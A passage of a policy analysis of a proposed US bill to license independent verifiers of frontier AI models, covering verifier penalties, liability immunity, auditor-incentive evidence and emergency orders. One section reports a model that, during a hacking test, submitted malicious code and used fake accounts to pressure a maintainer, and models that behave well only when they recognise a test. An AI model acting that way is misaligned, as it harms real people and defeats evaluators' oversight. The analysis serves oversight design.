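Section 5 forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting anything material in a report or opinion, but the penalty clause names only very large frontier developers. An IVO that approved safeguards it knew to be inadequate would therefore owe no fine under the bill, while a developer could owe up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation in its post-assessment report. A court might be able to order the IVO to comply, because the clause on injunctions refers to all of section 5, but that clause appears under the heading "Developer violations".

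The IVO would still risk its licence. Prosecutors could also charge it under the general law against lying to federal agencies, since its reports go to the Under Secretary. Neither sanction suits the most likely failure, an assessment that is too generous but not an outright lie. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that an IVO didn't believe its own judgement, and revoking a licence is a drastic step in a market with two or three verifiers.

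Congress could add IVOs to the penalty clause and extend the ban to reckless misstatements. The fine could be a multiple of the assessment fee, so it would hurt a large firm without necessarily bankrupting a small one.

### Immunity from lawsuits

If a model caused a catastrophe, an IVO that held a licence when it assessed the model would be immune under federal and state law from victims' claims over their losses. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct.

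The House of Representatives text borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A victim would have to show that the IVO:

- acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose
- knew that it had no legal or factual justification
- disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

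The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, where a claim need only be more likely true than not. Proof of intent is often in internal emails, but the victim could not demand documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on its request. Some valid claims would probably fail at that stage for lack of evidence.

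An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's guidelines could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. One that knowingly lied in a report would have broken those obligations, so it could not use this defence.

The exception does not cover property, which is very hard to justify. If a model carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $3 billion of data without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO for their losses, even if they could prove that the IVO had taken a bribe to approve the model.

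The case for some immunity is reasonable and rests mainly on the cost and availability of insurance. If an IVO faced a one in 1,000 chance each year of owing $10 billion, its expected annual cost would be $10 million, or half of a $20 million fee. An insurer would charge more than that, and might refuse to cover a risk it had no data to price. The developer, not the IVO, also builds the model, decides whether to release it and earns the profits, and it would remain open to lawsuits.

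Unlimited liability might also make the reports worse, because assessors who feared being judged in hindsight by a jury would have reason to fill them with disclaimers. And unlimited liability would add little deterrence for a small IVO with $30 million in assets, since a $100 million judgment would bankrupt it just as a $10 billion one would.

These arguments support limiting liability but not removing nearly all of it. For instance, Congress could let victims sue an IVO for a reckless assessment and cap the damages at three years of the fees its client pays, or $60 million in the example above. Insurers could probably cover that amount.

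In the reactions collected by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Freedman calls for verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Near-total immunity fits poorly with that aim.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an assessor comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Many factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, much as the Under Secretary would license IVOs, but each factory chose and paid its own.

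The sample contained 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left the others with the ordinary one. The table compares the two systems with the July bill.

| Feature | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The plant | Random draw | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Presumably the developer |
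| Fee | Negotiated | Fixed | Not specified |
| Repeat checks by someone else | Not routine | Routine, on a random sample | Only if the Under Secretary orders them |
| Extra pay for accuracy | No | In the second year | Not specified |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The true figure was 59 percent, according to independent measurements. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

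Auditors in the reformed system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the reformed one. Their skills were the same in both, so this is strong evidence that the incentives made the difference.

Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much pollution readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment statewide.

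The trial shows that certifying auditors was not enough to make them honest. But it combined random assignment, central payment and repeat checks, so the results do not show how much each contributed. If auditors became honest mainly because someone might repeat their measurements, assigning IVOs without checking their work would achieve much less.

Repeat checks would also be harder for AI than for chimney emissions, where a second technician can put a probe in the same chimney a few days later and compare the numbers. A second IVO could rerun a test of a model's hacking skill, but it might reasonably weigh the model's benefits and risks differently from the first. Paying IVOs for accuracy would be harder still, because there would be no known right answer to compare their judgements with.

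The effect on companies' behaviour may carry over less well than the effect on auditors' honesty. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that polluted heavily, so the worst polluters had a reason to clean up once auditors reported the truth. An IVO's honest report would lead only to recommendations, unless the danger was imminent enough for an emergency order.

### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. This made the borrower both the client and the subject of the assessment, as a developer would be with its IVO.

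*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings from a period when Moody's charged issuers but Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average. After S&P started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

The consequences became serious when banks began selling many complex mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis, found that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated that highly in 2006. Leniency does not explain all of those mistakes, because poor models and a nationwide fall in house prices also contributed.

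Competition did not improve credit ratings, though Fathom expects it to improve IVOs' methods. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, examined the growth of a third agency, Fitch, which gave issuers an alternative to Moody's and S&P. As Fitch gained business, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

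This comparison holds fairly well. A few large banks arranged many of the mortgage deals, so an agency that upset one bank could lose a lot of business, as an IVO could. An IVO is worse off in one respect, because catastrophes are too rare to give it a track record comparable to an agency's. Investors eventually find out which bonds default, and an agency's record on ordinary corporate bonds builds up over thousands of cases.

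Credit rating agencies have paid for some of their failures. In 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department and several states. The July bill has no comparable penalty for an IVO.

Congress also considered stopping issuers from choosing their own rating agencies. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to complex securities. The final law instead required a study and let the Securities and Exchange Commission decide whether to set up such a system, which it never did.

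### Company auditors before and after 2002

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work, much of it consulting. Andersen risked losing both if it challenged Enron's accounts.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The company still pays its auditor, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the executives whose accounts are being checked, now hires the firm. The Act bans auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit and requires a new lead partner after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a top financial job at the client, the firm generally must wait a year before auditing that company again.

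The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audits and disciplines firms. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections and others in countries that refused them. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls.

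Inspection has not solved the problem. The PCAOB found that in 46 percent of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, this is a poor result for an old profession with detailed rules, two decades after the reform.

Several of these measures would suit IVOs. The July bill does not require a waiting period before an assessor can take a job at a developer, even though a leading laboratory could offer an IVO's best testers much higher pay. It also does not require the lead assessor to change after a few years. Both rules would be easy to apply even with five clients.

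Verifiers are harder to discipline when there are few of them. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four big accounting firms, including KPMG. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to helping clients evade taxes, prosecutors agreed to defer the case in return for $456 million and reforms. Many observers thought prosecutors were reluctant to reduce four firms to three. If there were only two IVOs, the Under Secretary would face the same problem, which is another reason to have fines as well as revocation.

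### Letting the government assign evaluators

The November revision would let the government assign evaluators to developers and would guarantee the evaluators access. Assignment could make leniency much less useful for winning new business. Random assignment would work even with only two IVOs, because pleasing a developer would not improve an IVO's chance of getting the next job. That matters because ARI expects the private market for checking developers' safety work to take years to set up.

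An IVO that insisted on its access rights under the July bill could lose its contract, while an assigned evaluator could insist without that risk. The developer could still reward a friendly evaluator in other ways, such as by answering its questions faster.

Several details will decide how well assignment works:

- Whether the government must assign every evaluator or only may. If assignment is optional, officials could leave most choices to the developers, and an IVO would still have to compete for their approval.
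- How the government chooses. A random draw protects against favouritism, but an official might prefer to match an evaluator's skills to a model's risks. One compromise is to draw at random from the IVOs qualified for the job.
- Who sets the fee and pays it. If the developer negotiates the fee, it can still put pressure on an evaluator it did not choose.
- How long an assignment lasts. A new evaluator might need months to understand a developer's systems, but a long assignment gives the two sides time to become friendly.
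- Who checks the evaluator. The July bill lets the Under Secretary order a second assessment to validate the first, and doing this regularly and at random would come closest to the repeat checks in Gujarat.

The July bill provides only for registration fees. To create a central pool for assessment fees, Congress would have to give the office clear legal authority to collect the money and pay it to the evaluators.

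Developers could fairly object to frequent changes of evaluator, because an evaluator that moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would know both companies' secrets. Confidentiality rules would help, and the government could bar staff who had worked on one developer's assessment from working on a competitor's for a year or two. With very few IVOs, that restriction might leave too few qualified people.

Assignment would also make evaluators more dependent on the government, which has interests of its own. An administration could assign the harshest evaluator to a company it disliked, or a lenient one to a company it favoured. Under the July bill, the Senate would not vote on the Under Secretary's appointment.

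PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at a Commerce Department AI centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division. The article does not show that the White House changed any test result, but the same informal influence could affect the choice of evaluators.

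The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to accredit auditors, collect industry fees and assign auditors to companies. It also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. One, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. Congress therefore could not protect a new clearinghouse from political pressure just by calling it independent.

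The federation's fee system would be voluntary, a serious weakness because the developers with the most to hide could stay out. The FRONTIER Act could avoid this by making every very large developer pay into the pool. If officials then published the list of qualified IVOs and held each draw in public, neither the developer nor the White House could easily choose an IVO it favoured.

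## Can verifiers tell whether catastrophic risk is adequately mitigated?

Even an IVO that no developer could influence would need a way to judge whether safeguards are good enough. The July bill's test for this is hard to apply. Outside evaluators have become fairly good at finding flaws in a company's safety argument but are much worse at estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

### Weighing benefits against risk

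Under the House of Representatives text, mitigation is acceptable if it is "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a frontier model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The assessor has to consider the probability and size of both the benefits and the harms, but the text sets no upper limit on risk. Aviation regulators, by contrast, expect any failure that would bring down an airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour, however useful the plane is.

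Suppose a model brings benefits worth $5 billion a year, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone will use it to start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If each life counts as $13 million, roughly the figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, the epidemic would be a loss of $1.3 trillion. The expected loss is

0.001 × $1.3 trillion = $1.3 billion a year

and the model passes easily. If the probability is really 1 in 100, the expected loss is $13 billion and the model fails. The verdict changes at about 1 in 260.

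Nobody can establish such a probability from experience, because it would take about 780 years without an epidemic to be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance was below 1 in 260. An assessor would have to estimate it by multiplying guesses. For example, 10 people a year might seek the model's help with such an attack, 1 in 100 of them might get past the safeguards, and 1 in 100 of those might succeed, which gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000. If the true value of each was a little more than twice the guess, this estimate would be ten times too low.

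A model with larger benefits could also pass with a higher risk. If the same model were worth $50 billion a year, it could pass with an almost 1 in 26 chance each year of killing 100,000 people.

There is still a reasonable case for weighing benefits. If a model's medical research saved 5,000 lives a year, that benefit would outweigh a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, yet a strict ceiling on risk might forbid the model. A ceiling would also require estimating the same uncertain probability, but the assessor would not have to estimate the benefits as well.

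Another weakness is that the standard depends only on the totals. Suppose a $20 million filter would halve the risk in the first example, preventing an expected loss of $650 million a year. The IVO's report has to recommend corrective actions only if they are "necessary to achieve" acceptable mitigation, and the model already passes without the filter. Congress could fix this by also requiring any safeguard that clearly prevents more harm than it costs.

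### Who counts the benefits?

The July bill does not specify who estimates a model's benefits. The IVO presumably would, since it cannot reach a verdict without an estimate. But an applicant would not have to explain in its plan how it would estimate benefits, and an assessment report would not have to include any figure for them. An IVO would probably start from the developer's forecasts, which are likely to be optimistic.

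The baseline for measuring a model's benefits is also unclear. If customers could get 95 percent of the same value from a rival's model, the model in the first example adds only $250 million a year and fails the test. Most models that are not far ahead of their rivals would fail if benefits were measured this way, so IVOs would probably count the whole $5 billion. They could then count the same benefits for each of several nearly identical models.

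The comparison is also uneven, because every kind of benefit seems to count, but the only harms that count are catastrophic risks as the bill defines them. Ordinary fraud and most industrial accidents would not count, even if they were common.

The bill has no rule for people who bear the risk and gain nothing. Someone who has never used the model could die in an epidemic it helped cause, while the benefits go to its subscribers and the company's shareholders. Read literally, the bill adds all the harms and benefits together. Federal agencies often do something similar when they weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation, but they usually publish the analysis and invite comments. Here a private independent verification organization (IVO) would make the trade-off in a report that the developer could partly redact. The Under Secretary could improve this by using the minimum requirements for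 assessments to make IVOs state their benefit estimates and report separately on the risk to people who do not use the model.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

The best recent evidence of what outsiders can learn from a cooperative developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent 11 weeks at the company, from August to October, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment. It received data including training metrics, computing use, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR description quoted in Mowshowitz's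 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

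Anthropic had detailed records on this question, yet the plausible answers still ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. The chance of an epidemic is much harder to estimate because there are no records of past cases.

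Faster research affects how long an assessment stays useful, though it is not in itself a catastrophic risk under the July bill. An IVO could wait six months between regular reports. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic would make a year's worth of progress in that time. Across METR's range of estimates, it would make 7 to 17 months' worth.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR was allowed to publish its broad conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers largely have to trust METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop research from accelerating further. Under the July bill, the public might see just as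 little, but the Under Secretary would receive the whole report.

METR's access varied a lot during 2026. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release with only 10 business days of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight.

| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
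|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests by METR | Could review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Review of a report on misaligned models, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

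A reader who knew only that METR had "evaluated" Anthropic could not tell these apart. IVO reports would at least have to describe their methods and any material limits on access.

### Finding flaws in a safety argument

METR has been more successful at judging whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

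METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of mid-July, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion piece to the November assessment. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

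An IVO could do this kind of work now. The work does not require a precise probability, and it can catch mistakes that a company's own staff have missed. It also fits the bill's requirement to identify any "material weakness" in a developer's safeguards. But the IVO also has to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risk, which is harder.

### When a model suspects a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the institute's search for the causes. When AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's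 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know whether its good test results come from better training or from recognising the test. Better training should also improve the model's behaviour with customers, while recognising a test would not. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in 5 percent of real tasks, but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, an evaluator will see harmful behaviour in only 1 percent of them, and will underestimate the rate of harm by a factor of five even if they run the tests correctly.

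In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the original test. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. An IVO therefore cannot rely on asking a model what it would do.

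Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, and it means failing a test should usually count for more than passing one. An IVO should also study how a model behaves in ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. The July bill would help by letting the IVO ask for records of a model's use inside the company. AISI had no comparable legal right to test models. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released its next Mythos model without giving it to the institute, which it had never done before.

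### Tools, attempts and money

Test results also depend on what the evaluator gives the model to work with. According to Fathom's summary of guidance on outside evaluations that OpenAI published on 29 May 2026, a model's performance depends on the tools, memory, budget and supporting software around it. Fathom compares testing the model alone to crash-testing an engine instead of a car.

The budget alone can change an evaluation's result. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of breaking into a certain system on each independent attempt, and each attempt costs $20. An evaluator who pays for 10 attempts spends $200 and has about a 10 percent chance of seeing a break-in. A criminal who pays for 300 attempts spends $6,000 and has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding. The evaluator could honestly report that the model usually fails, even though a criminal with the larger budget would very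 likely get in.

The gap may be even larger for models that a company uses in-house. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who suggests that AI companies can use about 10,000 times as much computing on their own models as the public can. This is a loose estimate, but few outside evaluators could match even a small part of that. An IVO would need computing from the developer to test what the developer's models could do at full scale. The bill's list of things a developer must provide does not mention computing, though Congress could easily add it.

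Better models also make testing more expensive. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Cost is likely part of the problem. To find out how hard a set of 100 tasks is, an evaluator might pay three experts $100 an hour to attempt each one. This costs $30,000 if each task takes an hour, but $1.2 million if each takes 40 hours. The evaluator may then need to replace the tasks once models can do them all.

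### How much assurance can an audit give?

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has tried to make the differences between audits easier to see. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit in January 2026 to push for outside audits of frontier models, as Fortune (2026) reported. In the same month, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels:

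- Level 1 is the best current practice. Auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company provides.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information and looks at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Auditors would take progressively less on trust, and at level 4 they would monitor continuously and could rule out significant deception by the company.

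METR's November assessment went beyond level 1 in its access to internal data, but it covered only one question. A full IVO assessment would need something like level 2 for every kind of catastrophic risk. The July bill provides much of the access an IVO would need, and it covers governance and internal use as well as released models. But it does not require the IVO to report how confident it is in its conclusions. Two reports could both conclude that a developer's safeguards were adequate, even if one IVO had tested the models for months and the other had mostly read documents.

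Brundage and colleagues also want findings to include the conditions under which they remain valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, an IVO might approve a model's safeguards on condition that the developer does not let customers fine-tune the model. If the developer started offering fine-tuning, the approval would end at once, whereas under the bill it would stand until the IVO withdrew it.

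### Should licensing wait for better methods?

Writing in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on a safety benchmark may only have learned to do well on that benchmark. Companies' claims are also too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. She thinks the most urgent need is for outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge their work.

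Cotra's argument gives the best reason for Congress to delay licences, although she does not argue for a delay herself and considers verification a valuable role for outside groups to aim for. A government licence would suggest to the public that an IVO can tell whether catastrophic risks are adequately mitigated, which nobody can yet do for some risks. Customers might trust a model more because an IVO had approved it, and officials might relax. The bill's secrecy rules would make it hard for outside scientists to detect an overconfident approval.

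Supporters of IVOs reply that methods improve through use. Fathom wants IVOs to examine models with their own tools instead of just confirming that developers do what they promise. Regular fees would pay for better tools, and an IVO that relied on obsolete methods could lose its licence. Brundage and colleagues similarly call for immediate investment in pilot audits, but warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise without good standards.

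METR's experience partly supports this reply. Between May and November, it went from criticising Anthropic's staff survey to studying the company from the inside, and it learned much more. But METR did this without a licence or a fee, so its progress does not show that a paying market is necessary. The clearer lesson is that verifiers need access, which Anthropic chose to grant and could presumably withdraw. The July bill would legally require the largest developers to grant it.

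Waiting for mature methods therefore seems like a mistake, since evaluators need access to develop them. It would be better to start licensing but ask IVOs for more modest conclusions. An IVO could give a range for each major risk, state its assurance level, and list the assumptions its verdict depends on. In the epidemic example, it might report a yearly probability between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 100. That range includes the point where the verdict changes, so the IVO should conclude that nobody knows whether the model meets the standard.

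The July bill leaves little room for that conclusion, because the IVO's opinion must state whether the developer's response is adequate. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence about a company's finances can decline to give an opinion. Congress could give IVOs the same option and specify what happens when they use it. The current wording suggests that doubt should count against the developer, because mitigation must be adequate "to ensure" that the benefits outweigh the risk. But many IVOs would probably hesitate to fail a popular model on that basis unless the rules required it.

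### Are there enough evaluators?

METR's November assessment took a small team about 28 person-weeks to answer one difficult question at one company. An IVO would have to cover far more. A full assessment might plausibly need six teams of four, covering biological weapons, other weapons of mass destruction, hacking, the model's own conduct, the security of its weights, and the company's governance. That is 24 people for each developer, or 120 for five. If a second IVO repeated a quarter of the work, the total would be 150.

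Money should not be the main obstacle to verification. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* reports that AVERI was seeking $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, 150 evaluators would cost about $70 million a year. Split among the five developers, that is $14 million each, a tiny share of what they spend on AI.

Finding qualified people would be harder. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes one of the closest working arrangements between an evaluator and a developer, which involves just six evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. Large consulting firms can supply many people who know about governance and computer security,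 but far fewer who know how to test a frontier model. Many people with that expertise work for the developers.

A rough guess is that 100 to 200 people outside the developers and governments could lead or carry out this work today with little extra training. That would be enough for partial assessments of five developers, but probably not for two or three competing IVOs that each covered every risk. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire auditors, who would draw on the same people.

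The shortage should ease before the July bill's requirements take effect, because even on a fairly quick timetable developers might not have to hire an IVO until 2029. By then, biologists and security specialists could learn the AI side, and an IVO could subcontract to them. Experts on whether a model might deceive its evaluators or escape control will be harder to find, because the methods for assessing those risks are still new. The Under Secretary could address this by first licensing organisations to assess only the risks they understand well, but the bill does not provide for partial licences.

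## When could the government order changes or stop a model?

Under the July bill, a developer does not have to adopt the corrections its IVO recommends. It would arguably comply by answering that it intends to take no corrective action. Refusing openly might be safer than promising a fix it never meant to make, because the false promise could lead to a fine for misrepresentation and the refusal would not.

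There are two possible ways around this, both weak. If a developer's own framework promised to follow its IVO's recommendations, breaking that promise would violate section 4, but few developers would volunteer to make one. The Under Secretary must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might cover developers as well as IVOs. But the fines in section 5 apply to violations of listed parts of that section, not of the Under Secretary's rules, so a developer could probably break such a rule without being fined.

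The government itself can restrict a model only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Fathom asked for tools to act "upstream" of that point. In the earlier virology example, officials could know for months that the IVO considered the developer's response inadequate but do little except order another assessment.

### Corrective orders in the November revision

The November revision would let the government order a specific correction, backed by penalties and court action. Officials could, for example, give the developer a week to restrict detailed virology answers to verified researchers. The IVO would still find the problem, but a public official would decide whether to require the fix. This division is sensible because an IVO's recommendation could be wrong and courts are wary of laws that let private bodies regulate other companies.

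The courts matter because some developers could afford to pay a fine and carry on. Suppose obeying an order to restrict the answers for 90 days would cost a developer $150 million in sales. If the penalty were $1 million a day, as for most violations of the July bill, ignoring the order would cost at most $90 million. A judge's order is harder to ignore, because executives who defy it can go to jail for contempt.

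If the final wording let officials act only on an IVO's recommendation, they could not order changes from a smaller developer that has no IVO. Developers should be able to propose a different fix that works equally well, since their engineers know the model best. If the wording allowed a corrective order to delay a release until the developer complied, the power would be close to the pre-release approval that other bills propose.

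### What counts as imminent?

The House of Representatives text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Taken literally, the definition of imminent risk covers any model that creates such a chance today, even if nobody expects an attack for years. That is broader than the ordinary English meaning, in which an imminent catastrophe is days or perhaps weeks away.

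On that reading, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that an IVO had approved, because section 8 does not account for a model's benefits. The model in the earlier epidemic example meets the acceptable mitigation standard, but the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it.

A court would probably read the definition of "imminent" more narrowly. Section 5 requires an IVO to refer a developer's inadequate safeguards to the Secretary only if they pose an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would make little sense if every catastrophic risk were imminent. But a power this strong should not depend on a court making that inference. Congress could define a risk as imminent when a catastrophe might well happen before a corrective order could prevent it.

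### How an emergency order would unfold

The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before issuing an order, but could go ahead over the Under Secretary's objections. The order could halt a training run, a public release or use inside the company. A much narrower order could, for example, bar a model from running as an agent with internet access unless a person monitors it.

Each order would have to describe where the danger comes from, set a timetable for compliance and state the criteria for lifting it. If the developer could remove the danger by changing something, the order would have to describe the change. The Secretary could therefore use an emergency order to force a correction, but only at the last moment.

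The first order is provisional and requires only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer beforehand and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger left no time for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing and offer the chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

The table shows the slowest schedule the July bill allows if the developer asks for a hearing.

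| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the hearing decision, if the request came on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

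A developer could end a provisional order sooner by requesting a hearing earlier, because the order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If the developer requested a hearing on day 2 and the decision came on day 20, the Secretary would have until day 27 to issue a final order. If it never requested one, the Secretary could issue a final order at any time after day 10.

Once a provisional order's 45 days run out, the Secretary could issue another against the same activity only if the facts were materially different. A final order can only replace a provisional order that is still in force, and if the developer has requested a hearing, the final order must also wait for the hearing decision. A Secretary who let the 45 days run out could therefore lose the power to act on those facts at all. This gives officials a strong reason to act promptly, but a dangerous model could also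 return to the market because a hearing officer was slow.

A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

A developer that has fixed the problem can apply at any time to have all or part of an order lifted, which is quicker than going through the hearing. The Secretary must answer within 14 days, and must lift the order if the developer has met the stated criteria or the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk.

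### Hearings and limits on court review

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a standard the bill does not define. The Secretary would also have to give the developer all the information the order is based on. This is fair to the developer, but the bill makes no exception for classified material. If an intelligence agency learned that foreign hackers were about to misuse a model, the Secretary might have to choose between revealing the intelligence to the developer and basing the order on other evidence.

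The Secretary could appoint the hearing officer, so the department would in effect judge its own order. The rule on technical evidence offers some protection, because if the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment that applies them must accompany the final order. But the Secretary does not have to publish any methods, and could avoid this requirement by publishing none.

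Courts could review a provisional order only after a final order followed it. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no court could decide whether it was lawful, except on a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority violates the Constitution. A developer whose model earned $5 billion a year would lose about $600 million if an order stopped the model for 45 days, and the July bill provides no compensation for a mistaken order.

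The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The order would stay in force unless the court paused it. The judge would decide whether the Secretary had acted lawfully and given a reasoned explanation, not whether the judge would have reached the same conclusion. The losing side could appeal within 30 days.

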